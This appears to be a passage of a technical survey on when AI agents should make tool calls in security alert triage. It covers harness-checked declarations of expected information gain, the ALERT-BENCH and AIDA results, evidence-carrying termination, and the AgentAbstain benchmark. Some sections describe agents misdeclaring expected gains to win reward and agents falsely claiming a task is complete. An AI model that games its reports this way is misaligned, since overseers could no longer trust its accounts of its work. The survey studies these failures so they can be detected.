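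The difference between information gain and value of information explains the result. One search raised the average score by about 16 points before the 1-point penalty for searching, so it was nearly always worth making. But the rule compared a penalty in points with a gain in entropy, which have no common scale. The rule also misses confident errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer five times, its measured entropy is 0, so a search appears to offer no gain. The program also saved no searches, because it estimated the gain by running the search in a copy of the conversation. Di Gioia presents the test as an illustration that the rule can run on a real model, and the test does show this.

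### Requiring a declaration before each call

A harness could make the calculation a condition for every call. Before each one, the agent would have to declare its current estimate, the possible results, the decision that each result would change, and the expected gain. The harness would then refuse calls that fall short. For the threat feed, with a miss costing 50, two declarations might look like this:

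| | First feed | Second feed, a copy, after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Current estimate and decision | 20%, refer | 5.3%, close |
| Possible results | Flag (24%) or clean (76%) | Clean (100%) |
| Decision after each result | Flag: refer. Clean: close | Close |
| Expected gain | 0.28 bits | 0 bits |
| Value of information | 1.8 | 0 |
| Harness | Allows the call if it costs less than 1.8 | Refuses |

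The harness should do the arithmetic itself, as the experiments with BED-LLM and Ibis0 suggest. It can also check whether an agent's declaration is consistent. The estimates after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is, must average to the current estimate: 0.24 × 66.7% + 0.76 × 5.3% = 20%. An agent contradicts itself if it puts the chance of an attack at 20% now, but at 30% after a clean result and 60% after a flag.

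After each permitted call, the agent states its new estimate, and the harness records the realised gain next to the declared one. A single comparison is weak evidence of the declaration's accuracy, because even if the declaration was perfect, the feed's realised gain is −0.20 bits after a flag and +0.42 after a clean result. The harness therefore has to compare averages. If the agent declares 0.28 bits for a tool and the true average is 0.20, the harness needs about 45 calls to distinguish the difference from chance.

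Refusals need a limit too, because a refused tool call still uses a model call and the agent may well propose it again. For example, after two refusals in a row, the harness could withdraw the lookups and ask for a verdict or a referral. Software has to enforce the limit, because when Zhang and colleagues gave small models a broken tool, stating a price or a stopping rule did little to make them stop based on the evidence.

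The declaration would help with the payroll clerk's alert even without any numbers. Before the second reputation check, the agent would have to name a result that would change its decision. A second clean report wouldn't change it, because the agent still wouldn't know who had approved the login. The agent could say that a bad report would make the case more urgent, which would be a fair reason to run the check if the second service had its own sources.

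### Why an agent's own figures need checking

Agents are poor at predicting which calls will help. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a web search tool and asked them to describe 500 people, places and other subjects. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 for factual accuracy without searching and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it decided for itself, it searched for 32% of the subjects and scored 0.85, the same as without searching. If it had searched only where searching improved the answer, it would have searched for 39% of the subjects and scored 0.94. No real agent could reach that score, because it includes differences due to luck.

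Wu and colleagues distinguish a model's need for help, which depends on the model and the question, from the benefit of a call, which also depends on what the tool returns. They trained small classifiers on the internal activity of six open models. These predicted need better than most of the models did, but predicted benefit unreliably. An agent that declares an expected gain has to predict benefit, which is the harder of the two.

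The estimates are also unreliable. Igoe and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked hypotheses fairly well, but their probabilities scored no better than answering 50% every time. Every untrained model overreacted to new results. The worst, Qwen3 without reasoning, changed its estimates about eight times as much as the evidence justified.

A simple comparison of declared and realised gain would fail if the agent overreacted to evidence. Suppose the first feed has flagged an address and the agent treats a copy of that flag as independent evidence. Its estimate jumps from 67% to 94%, and the harness records a gain of 0.60 bits from a call that added no information. An agent could pass every check by declaring large gains and then becoming very confident.

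The harness must therefore compare the estimates with what analysts eventually found. A suitable penalty is the squared difference between the estimate and the truth, counting an attack as 1 and a harmless alert as 0. If the true chance of an attack is 67%, an agent that reports 67% has an average penalty of 0.22, and one that reports 94% has 0.30, so exaggerating increases the penalty. With enough closed cases, a team can also correct the estimates afterwards. This correction brought the models in Igoe and colleagues' study close to Ibis0's calibration, though it couldn't improve how they ranked the hypotheses.

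An agent may also declare whatever value helps it earn reward. If the harness refuses calls below 0.05 bits and training rewards correct answers, the agent can learn to declare 0.06 to keep making calls. If training rewards short runs, it can learn to declare 0 and stop. The agent can learn either behavior without intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever text leads to reward.

For common lookups, the harness can use the team's logs instead of the agent's estimate. The logs show how often each tool flagged attacks and harmless alerts, and whether two feeds ever disagreed. If two feeds gave the same result in 500 past cases, the harness can refuse a call to the second one, whatever the agent declares. These statistics are least reliable for attacks, because most teams see few of them. A feed that flagged 8 of 10 past attacks could have a true detection rate between about 44%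 and 97%. Attackers can also change that rate by switching to addresses that nobody has reported yet.

*Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) proposes recording realised gain to monitor agents, but makes it optional because many systems provide no reliable probabilities. Declared gains also seem best used for monitoring first. A team can log them, then let the harness refuse calls only for tools whose declared gains have proved accurate.

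### Calls that pay only in combination

Judging each call separately can rule out a useful sequence of calls. In the earlier case where a miss carries a loss of 100, one lookup is worth 0 because even a clean result leaves the chance of an attack at 5.3%, just above the threshold for referral. If the agent also has a second, independent feed, two clean results lower the chance to 1.2%, which is low enough to close the alert. Both results are clean in 65.6% of cases, and closing those alerts reduces the average loss per alert by 2.48.

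If each lookup costs 1 and the agent uses the second feed only after a clean result from the first, it spends 1.76 on average, for an average net gain of 0.72. A harness that requires each call to have positive net value on its own would block the first lookup and miss this gain.

Information gain is a less strict measure, since the first feed still provides 0.28 bits. But some pairs of calls provide almost no gain by either measure unless the agent makes both. For example, the agent may learn little from the country a login came from or from the employee's location until it knows both.

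Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, study this problem for the choice of which tools to give an agent before it starts. A task succeeds only if the agent has every tool it needs, so the first of two required tools has no value alone. Their method therefore compares stopping now with the best result from continuing to any later point in a ranked list of tools. In live tests on customer-service tasks, it reduced the number of lookup tools given to the agent from 7 to 4.4, with a similar success rate. The method chooses all the tools before any of them has run, so it can't react to their results.

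*SearchHorizonBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison during a run. A model predicts two chances of a correct answer: one if the agent answers now, and one if it may first search up to three more times. The difference is the expected gain from the extra searches together, including any that only prepare for later ones.

A declaration could work the same way. The agent would list two or three planned calls and the decision they might change, and the harness would reconsider the plan after every result. In the example, it would cancel the second lookup after a flag. The plan has to be short, or an agent could justify any call by claiming that a later one might make it useful.

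### The closest tests so far

No published experiment appears to have tested the full procedure, in which a tool-using agent states the information gain it expects and a harness compares that with the actual gain and refuses calls. Researchers have tested parts of it.

*ANTE* (2026) comes closest to the declaration. It trains a coding agent to write, before each tool call, a summary of the situation and a forecast of whether the command will run and whether a certain test will pass. An agent about to reproduce a bug should forecast that the test will fail. Separate code then compares the forecast with the result. But an agent can perfectly forecast the result of a pointless call, as with the copied feed, so accurate forecasts don't show that a call is worth making.

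*ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how individual tool calls affected an agent that answers questions about images with tools that read text or detect objects. The agent gave its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one in 11.8% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.9%. In the remaining 78.3%, it did not change whether the answer was right, though some of those calls may still have been useful later in the run.

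The researchers then trained a simple classifier to decide whether each proposed call should run. It takes the history and the request as input, and if it rejects the call, the agent receives a fixed message and continues. Calls per question fell from 2.73 to 1.02. Across two versions of the agent, token use fell to 64–69% of its former level, and accuracy stayed about the same.

This is good evidence that software outside the agent can refuse more than half of its calls without harm, at least for questions about images. The agent doesn't declare anything, so the result doesn't show whether declarations would improve the decisions. The classifier also learned from labels that marked a call as useful only if it corrected the answer immediately and the run ended well. Under that definition, if two lookups help only in combination, the first counts as waste.

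A security team could test the missing part with fairly little work. It would have its agent write declarations for a few hundred past alerts, without refusing any calls, and then check whether the calls with a high declared gain were the calls that moved the estimate towards the analysts' verdict. If a count of earlier calls to the same tool predicted this equally well, the declarations wouldn't justify the tokens they use.

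## A security alert benchmark in which more searching did not help

An unnecessary lookup may worsen an agent's assessment of a security alert, even if it turns up nothing new. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, published in October 2026, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues set up the same model in five ways and tested each version on the same 1,247 alerts. The four versions that could search more all missed more attacks than the one that could search least.

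### Five ways of organising one model

The researchers built the ALERT-BENCH benchmark from recordings of a simulated company network under attack. They replayed four days of logs through Wazuh, an open-source program that collects logs and raises alerts. In their sample, 225 alerts came from the attack and 1,022 from ordinary activity, such as employees logging in to their email. The attacker mostly scanned a web server, guessing the names of hidden directories and looking for weaknesses in its WordPress software.

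The agent starts with one alert and must either escalate it to an analyst or dismiss it. It has four tools for searching the surrounding logs and one for looking up machines. The model was GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

| Method | What the model does | Limit on tool calls | Attacks missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few calls, then decides | 3 | 91 |
| ReAct | Chooses each call after seeing the last result | 5 | 116 |
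| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its verdict | 7 | 115 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions that check its verdict | 10 | 158 |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes the majority verdict | 15 | 122 |

The researchers compare the methods by F1, a score that counts missed attacks and false alarms equally:

F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + attacks missed)

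A perfect system scores 1. Direct-Prompt did best, with a score of 268/360 = 0.744. It caught 134 attacks, missed 91 (40.4%) and raised about one false alarm. The other methods scored between 0.371 and 0.625. Chain-of-Verification did worst, although it used 33,438 tokens per alert, compared with 5,075 for Direct-Prompt.

This doesn't show that three is the right limit, because the methods differ in much more than their limits, and each made fewer calls on average than its limit allowed. Nobody ran ReAct with a limit of three, for example.

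More tool calls can also accompany better verdicts. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) tested a system of several specialised agents on alerts from real companies. The system made 3.1 tool calls per alert and had an F1 of 0.78 for alerts that needed action, while a single agent made 1.3 calls and had an F1 of 0.66. The system also used almost six times as many tokens. It follows a prepared set of checks for each kind of alert, so people had largely decided in advance which lookups were worth making, whereas the agents in ALERT-BENCH had to decide for themselves.

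### Empty searches read as reassurance

A method's chance of missing an attack depended heavily on whether its searches had returned any records. The table gives the figures for three of the methods, with counts calculated from the published percentages and totals.

| Method | Attacks dismissed after finding no records | Attacks dismissed after finding some |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 44 of 55 (80.0%) | 47 of 170 (27.6%) |
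| ReAct | 69 of 70 (98.6%) | 47 of 155 (30.3%) |
| Self-Refine | 50 of 52 (96.2%) | 65 of 173 (37.6%) |

Direct-Prompt and ReAct each missed 47 attacks in runs where they found at least one record. ReAct missed 25 more attacks than Direct-Prompt overall, and the whole difference comes from runs in which it found nothing. It found nothing on more attacks than Direct-Prompt did, and it dismissed all but one of those attacks. ReAct's higher limit should have made it easier to find at least one record, so it probably ran narrower searches.

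In this benchmark, finding no records did not make an attack any less likely, so an empty search was not a good reason to dismiss an alert. It would have been if attacks had usually left something for the search to find. Across the five methods, 1,148 dismissals followed a run that returned no records, and 211 of those alerts (18.4%) were attacks, compared with 18.0% of the whole sample. In Wald's terms, the likelihood ratio of an empty search was close to 1. A team could easily overlook this because more than 80% of those dismissals were correct anyway.

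An empty result can also come from a badly worded query. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a commercial service for finding people by job title and company size. A search for "vice_president", which wasn't the service's term, returned zero results and no error, as if no company of that size had a vice president. A harness can catch some of these failures by running the same kind of search for a record known to exist, such as the alert itself. If that search also returns nothing, the query is faulty.

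The link between empty searches and missed attacks is only an association, because the agents chose their own searches. An attack that leaves few traces can produce both an empty search and an unconvincing alert. An agent that already thinks an alert is harmless may also search carelessly. Tsegai and colleagues use the harmless alerts as a control, because the agents dismissed them about equally often whether or not their searches returned records, with rates differing by at most 2.8 percentage points. But every method dismissed more than 90% of the harmless alerts, so empty searches could not have raised that rate much.

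To show cause and effect, a researcher has to control what the agent finds. Zhang and colleagues did this by making a search tool fail, but their tasks were trivia questions. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *From Evidence to Action*, where agents must establish certain facts before taking actions such as refunding a duplicate charge. In 43 of the tasks, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable.

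The missing record made the three agents tested act less often, by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in about half of the runs. A warning in the instructions that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect. Adding irrelevant records to the evidence presented instead led the agents to make about one more lookup per task, but didn't clearly change whether they acted.

This is good evidence that agents will take a risky step without the record that should justify it, and that more lookups don't necessarily restrain them. But the experiment involved refunds rather than dismissed alerts, so it can't show how many of the 211 missed attacks were due to an empty search.

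### Self-review that made verdicts worse

Two of the five methods reach a verdict and then review it in the same conversation. In both cases, the first verdict was better.

| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed in the review | 95 | 157 |
| Wrong verdicts corrected | 16 | 25 |
| Right verdicts spoiled | 79 | 132 |
| F1 before the review | 0.665 | 0.669 |
| F1 after the review | 0.550 | 0.371 |

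Self-Refine made the model too suspicious, and false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification led the model to drop correct suspicions, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. Making the model generally more or less cautious therefore couldn't fix both problems. In 74 of the 95 changes made under Self-Refine, the model had retrieved nothing new and had only reinterpreted the information it already had.

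Self-review can help on other tasks. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models revise their own answers. On school mathematics problems, revision raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 25.5 points, although it made 19.1% of the model's correct answers wrong. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found the most consistent gains on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. A model can redo a sum from the numbers in the question, but it can't determine whether a web request was hostile by rereading the same few log lines.

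A reviewer who hasn't seen the original reasoning might do better, but the evidence for this is not strong. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on finding 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text. Reviewing in a fresh session gave an F1 of 28.6%, which was clearly better than a second review in the original session (21.7%) but not clearly better than a single review in the original session (27.1%).

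### How AIDA investigates an alert

Based on these findings, Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA, which divides the work among three agents that run on the same model. It handles an alert as follows:

1. **Investigation.** The first agent, the Strategist, requests up to five searches. An ordinary program runs them and records the results in a log that no agent can overwrite. The log distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed.
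2. **Provisional verdict.** The Strategist classifies the alert as an attack or as harmless, cites its evidence and states its confidence. It can do this as soon as it considers the evidence sufficient. After five searches, the harness accepts nothing except a verdict.
3. **Challenge.** A second agent, the Adversary, sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can point to evidence that contradicts the verdict or name evidence that is missing. It rates the strength of its challenge from 0 to 1, and it can't run searches itself.
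4. **Judgment.** A third agent, the Judge, either decides the case or orders another round. To order one, it must say what evidence is missing.
5. **Further rounds.** The Strategist gets five more searches and the Judge's instruction, and keeps all the earlier evidence. In the third round, the Judge has to decide.

The design limits the inner loop to five searches and the outer loop to three rounds, so an alert can take at most 15 searches. Each round needs at most eight model calls (five search requests, the verdict, the challenge and the judgment), so an alert needs at most 24 calls.

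The forced verdict ends the search and also gives another agent a specific claim to challenge. An agent still collecting evidence can always justify one more lookup, but once it has answered "harmless", another agent can ask what would have to be true for that answer to be wrong. If nobody can name the missing evidence, there is no reason for another round.

AIDA also requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, because nobody may ever look at a dismissed alert again. The Judge's instructions allow it to dismiss an alert only if it finds a positive, harmless explanation or the alert's own contents show no sign of an attack. Finding no related threats isn't enough. To escalate an alert, the Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity.

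One test case shows how both standards were applied. The alert was for a successful login to an employee's email from an address inside the company. The Strategist found seven such logins in three minutes, concluded that a script was using the account, and called it an attack with 95% confidence. The Adversary replied that an email program that keeps reconnecting would look the same, and that the log contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the company. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

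The reasoning is weaker than the result, because an attacker who had the right password and controlled a machine inside the company would also have produced successful logins from an internal address, with no failures. The Judge accepted the absence of other suspicious activity because it rated the search of the account's history as complete enough. The stricter standard for dismissal therefore still depends on a model's assessment of what counts as complete.

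Another weakness is that AIDA's final verdict has to be either "attack" or "harmless", even when its tools can't settle which. With the payroll clerk's alert, the Adversary could rightly object after the first two lookups that nobody had asked the clerk, and no search tool could do that. Under AIDA's rules, the Judge would probably then escalate the login as an attack, so an analyst would at least see it, but with the wrong label. CORTEX has a category for insufficient evidence, but counts those alerts among the ones that need no action.

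### More calls before closing a case

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven attacks (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.958. It sent 18.4% of the alerts to analysts, while a perfect system would have sent 18.0%. It cost 10.9 cents per alert, against 1.6 cents for Direct-Prompt. Over the whole sample, AIDA cost about $116 more than Direct-Prompt and caught 84 more attacks, or $1.38 per additional attack.

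Attacks are much rarer among a real security team's alerts than in the benchmark. If 10 of 10,000 alerts were attacks and the error rates stayed the same, AIDA would catch nearly all ten but also raise about 117 false alarms. That number is still manageable, but most of the alerts that reached the analysts would be harmless.

AIDA made an average of 4.79 tool calls before dismissing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. Each of the five earlier methods made about as many calls before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, and four of them had found fewer records when they dismissed an alert than when they escalated one.

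With GPT-4.1, every case ended in the first round, where the Strategist has only five calls. To average 4.79 calls, it must have used all five in at least 79% of the dismissals. In most of these cases, the search ended because the Strategist reached the limit without concluding that it had enough evidence.

The extra model calls by Elastic's agents were wasted, but here there is a good reason to make more before dismissing an alert. An analyst will investigate an escalated alert anyway, but a dismissed attack can continue unnoticed. About 8% of the alerts that Direct-Prompt dismissed were attacks, compared with 0.7% for AIDA. By the cost-based threshold described earlier, a team that should refer any alert with more than a 5% chance of being an attack could accept AIDA's dismissals as a group, but not Direct-Prompt's.

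That comparison justifies AIDA's dismissals, but not necessarily every call behind them. On average, 2.78 of the 4.79 calls returned records. The researchers didn't test a version that had to dismiss after two or three calls, so the last calls may have contributed little.

AIDA was still more likely to miss an attack when its investigation included an empty search. It missed four of the ten attacks where this happened, but only three of the other 215. Each earlier method had empty searches in between 97 and 208 of its attack investigations. AIDA may have had so few partly because it escalated most attacks before making many calls.

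### Which part of AIDA deserves the credit

Tsegai and colleagues removed the agents in turn to find out what each one contributes, and ran the remaining agents on 300 of the alerts, 54 of which were attacks.

| Agents | Attacks missed | False alarms | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
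| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed as many attacks as the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. Their F1 scores differed by 0.035 (95% interval −0.004 to 0.093), which could be due to chance. Removing the Judge and letting the Adversary decide had the only clear effect, raising false alarms from one to nine.

F1 is also an odd way to choose among these versions, since AIDA's design assumes that a missed attack is worse than a false alarm. If a missed attack counts as much as 20 reviews, the Strategist and Judge without the Adversary did best, because they missed two fewer attacks than the full system and raised only three more false alarms. A difference of two attacks is too small to settle which version is better, but the table gives little reason to run all three agents.

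The main experiment supports the same conclusion. The Judge overturned the Strategist on 31 of the 1,247 alerts, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the Strategist had called an attack. The low rate of missed attacks was therefore due entirely to the Strategist. Its verdicts alone would have caught the same 218 attacks, with 43 false alarms instead of 12 and an F1 of about 0.90.

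The Judge may not need to be a language model either. The Adversary rated its challenge at 0.8 or higher in all 31 cases that the Judge overturned, and at 0.2 or lower in all 1,216 that it upheld. A line of code that reversed the verdict whenever the rating exceeded 0.5 would have produced the same decisions. But the threshold is easy to pick after seeing the results, and another model's ratings might not divide so clearly.

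The review probably still pays for itself by filtering out false alarms. If cost is proportional to tokens, the Adversary and the Judge cost about 9 cents per alert, or roughly $3.60 for each false alarm they removed, which is less than the $7 an analyst's review cost in the earlier example.

No case went beyond the first round with GPT-4.1, so the main experiment couldn't test whether having the Judge identify the missing evidence makes further searching more productive. That part of the design could help most against no-progress loops.

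It remains unclear why the Strategist did so much better than Direct-Prompt, which uses the same model and tools. The Strategist has five calls instead of three, a cleaner record of its results and a forced verdict. Its instructions also fit these alerts very well. They include advice that for scans, the alert's own text is often the only sign of an attack, and that a lack of related events isn't evidence that the alert is harmless. The paper includes AIDA's instructions but not those of the other five methods, so readers can't check whether those methods had similar advice.

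That advice could matter a great deal, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules, both about failed requests to a web server, and none of the harmless alerts did. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have scored an F1 of 0.989 without searching, which is better than AIDA. No team could know this in advance, and failed requests are often harmless on a real website. But the pattern means that ALERT-BENCH mostly measures whether an agent still escalates a suspicious alert after a search finds nothing.

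The five attacks that weren't web scans are a better test of searching. Three were flagged by a rule that also produced 273 harmless alerts, so an agent would have needed other evidence to recognise them. AIDA caught one of the five. Five attacks are far too few to judge AIDA by, but the result gives no sign that it is good at finding evidence the alert doesn't contain.

The lone Strategist's result fits a broader pattern. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with five multi-agent designs on questions that require linking several facts. With the same number of thinking tokens, the single agents generally did as well or better. The fairest comparison would give AIDA's Strategist the full system's budget of 37,000 tokens, but nobody has done this yet.

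### Weaker models and a second scenario

The researchers also ran all of AIDA on five open models, using the same 300 alerts.

| Model | Attacks missed | Escalated alerts that were attacks | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.7% | 10.4% | 0.098 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.1% | 57.8% | 0.656 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 86.8% | 0.717 |
| Gemma4 31B | 0% | 63.5% | 0.777 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 7.4% | 98.0% | 0.952 |

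Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, got the same score as GPT-4.1. Only 10.4% of the alerts that Llama 3.1 8B escalated were attacks, which is worse than chance because attacks made up 18% of the sample. AIDA's structure therefore can't make up for a model that reads the evidence badly, though a model's size doesn't reliably predict whether it will.

Some of these models did use further rounds. GPT-OSS 120B corrected seven wrong verdicts that way and changed no correct ones to wrong. With Llama 3.1 8B, further rounds corrected 18 wrong verdicts but changed 33 correct ones to wrong. Because the effect differed between models under the same rules, a team should measure it for its own model before allowing a second round. The three-round limit at least keeps the harm from continuing.

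In a second scenario, the researchers ran AIDA with GPT-4.1 and unchanged instructions on 337 alerts, 20 of them attacks. It caught 19 and raised two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.927. With only 20 attacks, the true share of misses could be between about 1% and 24%. The researchers report no results for the five earlier methods on these alerts, so we can't tell whether AIDA kept its advantage over them.

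The new scenario is also closely related to the first. Both come from eight simulations that Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023) turned into a set of labelled alerts in *Introducing a New Alert Data Set for Multi-Step Attack Analysis*. All eight use the same kind of network, simulated employees and the same two attacks, but they vary in features such as the number of servers and the intensity of the scans. Both scenarios belong to the half with lighter scanning.

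The researchers had refined AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the first scenario. The instructions mention traces of attackers' tools and patterns of stolen data leaving the network, and the simulated attacks include both. These signs are also common in real attacks, so the overlap doesn't prove that the researchers tailored the instructions to the data. But instructions refined on some alerts are more likely to work on others from the same source, so a test on another company's alerts would be much stronger evidence that they work elsewhere.

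The one attack that AIDA missed in the second scenario was part of a scan that tried many web addresses in turn. The Strategist searched for the exact address in the alert, which the attacker had tried only once, so the search returned only the original alert. The Strategist then treated the alert as an isolated event, and the Adversary and the Judge agreed. A search for the sender would probably have revealed the rest of the scan.

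## Making agents hand unresolved cases to a person

AIDA must classify every alert as an attack or harmless, and many harnesses likewise require an answer when a run reaches its limit. Forcing an answer can only help on a trivia benchmark, because a blank counts as wrong, but it can do damage in alert triage. Wrongly guessing "harmless" can end the investigation of a real attack. Wrongly guessing "attack" is safer, but it may lock an innocent employee out of the payroll system.

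The agent therefore needs a third outcome, "unresolved, recommend human review", and the team has to score it properly. Suppose a correct verdict earns one point, while a wrong verdict and a referral both earn nothing. The agent then loses nothing by guessing, even if it has only a 5% chance of being right. Now suppose a wrong verdict costs *w* points. An agent with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*w* on average by answering, and 0 by referring. It should refer when

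*p* < *w* / (1 + *w*)

With *w* = 1, the agent should refer a case whenever it is less than 50% sure. With *w* = 19, it has to be 95% sure to give a verdict. For closing an alert, this is the same as the 5% referral threshold worked out earlier from the costs of a review and a missed attack. A team can set a high *w* for closing a real attack and a low one for a false alarm. The agent has no reason to refer everything, because a correct verdict still scores higher than a referral.

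*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* similarly proposes "quitting" as an explicit option for agents that lack confidence. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* includes escalation to a manual process among the planned responses to a failed tool.

### Refusing to accept an answer without evidence

An agent that may refer a case can still announce that it has solved it. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, gives that decision to a program. The agent may end a run as complete only if the program can trace every required part of the answer to recorded tool results. Liu calls this evidence-carrying termination. It uses three documents:

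- **The contract** lists what the answer must contain, which calculations the agent may use, and which people, things and dates the evidence must cover. The agent can't write or change it during the run.
- **The ledger** records every tool call, its result, whether it succeeded and what it covered.
- **The certificate** is the agent's proposed answer. For each claim, it names the ledger entries and the calculation that support it.

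The program first checks that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, and that no required claim is missing. It then checks that each cited call exists, succeeded and covered the right subject and period. Finally, it recomputes the claimed value from the recorded results without running the tools again.

For the payroll clerk's alert, the contract might require the number of VPN logins on the account in the past 90 days. The agent claims there were none and cites the login history. If that history covers only the past week, the program rejects the claim, even though the number may be correct. It also rejects the claim if the agent looked up a colleague's account by mistake.

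To test the method, Liu made eight faulty versions of each of 36 correctly finished tasks. Each version had a different fault, such as a changed number, a missing part or a reference to a call that never happened, so none of the 288 runs should have counted as complete.

| Method | Faulty runs accepted, of 288 | Sound runs rejected, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 |
| Existing termination check | 252 | 0 |
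| Language model that reads the whole log | 56 | 18 |

The comparison with the 252 is less impressive than it looks, because the existing check did no better than accepting the agent's claim that it had finished. It decided all of these cases by simple shortcuts, without calling a model, and the only faulty runs it stopped were the 36 in which the agent was repeating a call. The model that read the whole log, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a stronger baseline, though it also rejected half of the sound runs. It is now old, so a current model would probably do better.

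The zero is also partly a result of Liu's choice of faults, which match what the program checks. Liu says that this favours the program. When Liu switched off the recalculation, the program accepted all 36 runs with a changed number. It would likewise accept a mistake that no check covers.

### What happens to runs that fail the check

Liu also tested the method in live runs that allowed up to four attempts to finish and three further tool calls. In the main analysis, 66 runs began with a sound answer and 66 with an incomplete or faulty one. Evidence-carrying termination ended none of the second group prematurely, while the existing check, together with the software around it, ended 40.

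When a check fails, the program returns "continue" with a reason, such as evidence that covers the wrong dates, and the agent tries again instead of the case going to a person. In 18 of the 66 faulty runs, the agent took a successful recovery step, and 17 of those runs reached a supported answer.

According to the published totals, 97 of the 132 runs reached a supported answer with the new method, evidence-carrying termination. It rejected none of the 66 sound runs, so 31 of the 66 faulty runs must have succeeded, some apparently by correcting the certificate without a recovery step. The other 35 ended with no accepted answer. By the same calculation, the existing check produced 26 supported answers and 40 premature endings on the faulty runs. The new method therefore produced five more supported answers, and the 35 runs it left unfinished might otherwise have ended in a false claim of success.

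That is a good trade if someone handles the 35. Liu's program treats being stuck as a separate decision, which needs its own rule for when recovery is no longer possible. A triage agent needs such a rule too. Without one, a contract that requires the agent to say who approved the clerk's login will restart it endlessly, like the report check described earlier. After a set number of failures, the harness should accept a referral instead and attach the reasons for the rejections.

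The check adds only about 4,700 tokens and a quarter of a cent to each run. It is less certain whether it would work as well on real alerts. Liu's tasks use invented databases, tools that always behave predictably, and questions with exact answers, such as a total or a ranking. A real alert can depend on whether the clerk was tricked, which can't be calculated from records.

The method also certifies only that the records support the answer. If a thief has the clerk's phone, the log will accurately show an approval on that phone, and a certificate that cites it will pass. A contract for alerts should therefore require only what the tools can establish, and leave the question of intent to the person who receives the referral.

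### Eight situations in which an agent should hold back

Liu's program can catch an unsupported answer, but a team also wants the agent itself to recognise when it shouldn't proceed. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated offices, mailboxes, banks and similar settings. Each pair has a sound task that the agent should carry out and an almost identical one containing a single problem that should make it refuse or ask the user.

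An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores 0%, and one that decides at random can't score more than 25%.

The problems fall into eight kinds. The last column gives the average score of the 17 models tested, calculated from their published results.

| Situation | Example | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | Send "the patient's record", without saying which patient | 51% |
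| Ambiguous request | "Clean up" a mailbox, which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | 39% |
| Contradictory requirements | Two conditions that can't both hold | 33% |
| High stakes without clear intent | Post the user's salary in a company chat | 36% |
| No suitable tool | Send a chat message using only email tools | 67% |
| Failure of an essential tool | The only tool for one step keeps returning errors | 56% |
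| Conflicting evidence | The user says the meeting is at two, the calendar says three | 28% |
| Risk found along the way | Files in a "temporary" folder are marked "do not delete" | 55% |

An agent can spot the first five kinds of problem before it calls a tool, but it discovers the last three only by using its tools. The payroll clerk's alert resembles two of these kinds at once. The agent has no tool for asking the clerk, which is the kind of problem that models handle best. The evidence also conflicts, because the VPN is unfamiliar but the approval came from the right phone, and models handle conflicting evidence worst.

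| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 65% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 79% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 61% | 53% |
| GLM-5 | 82% | 62% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 44% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87% | 43% | 37% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 52% | 33% |

The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, got the same score but erred in different directions. Gemini proceeded too readily, while Claude was the only one of the 17 models that held back more reliably than it acted. In triage, an agent that proceeds too readily closes alerts about real attacks, and one that holds back too often fills the analysts' queue, so a team can't choose between these models by score alone. Each model did each task once, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger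 models since, which may do better. But being good at the sound tasks did not make a model better at holding back on the faulty versions.

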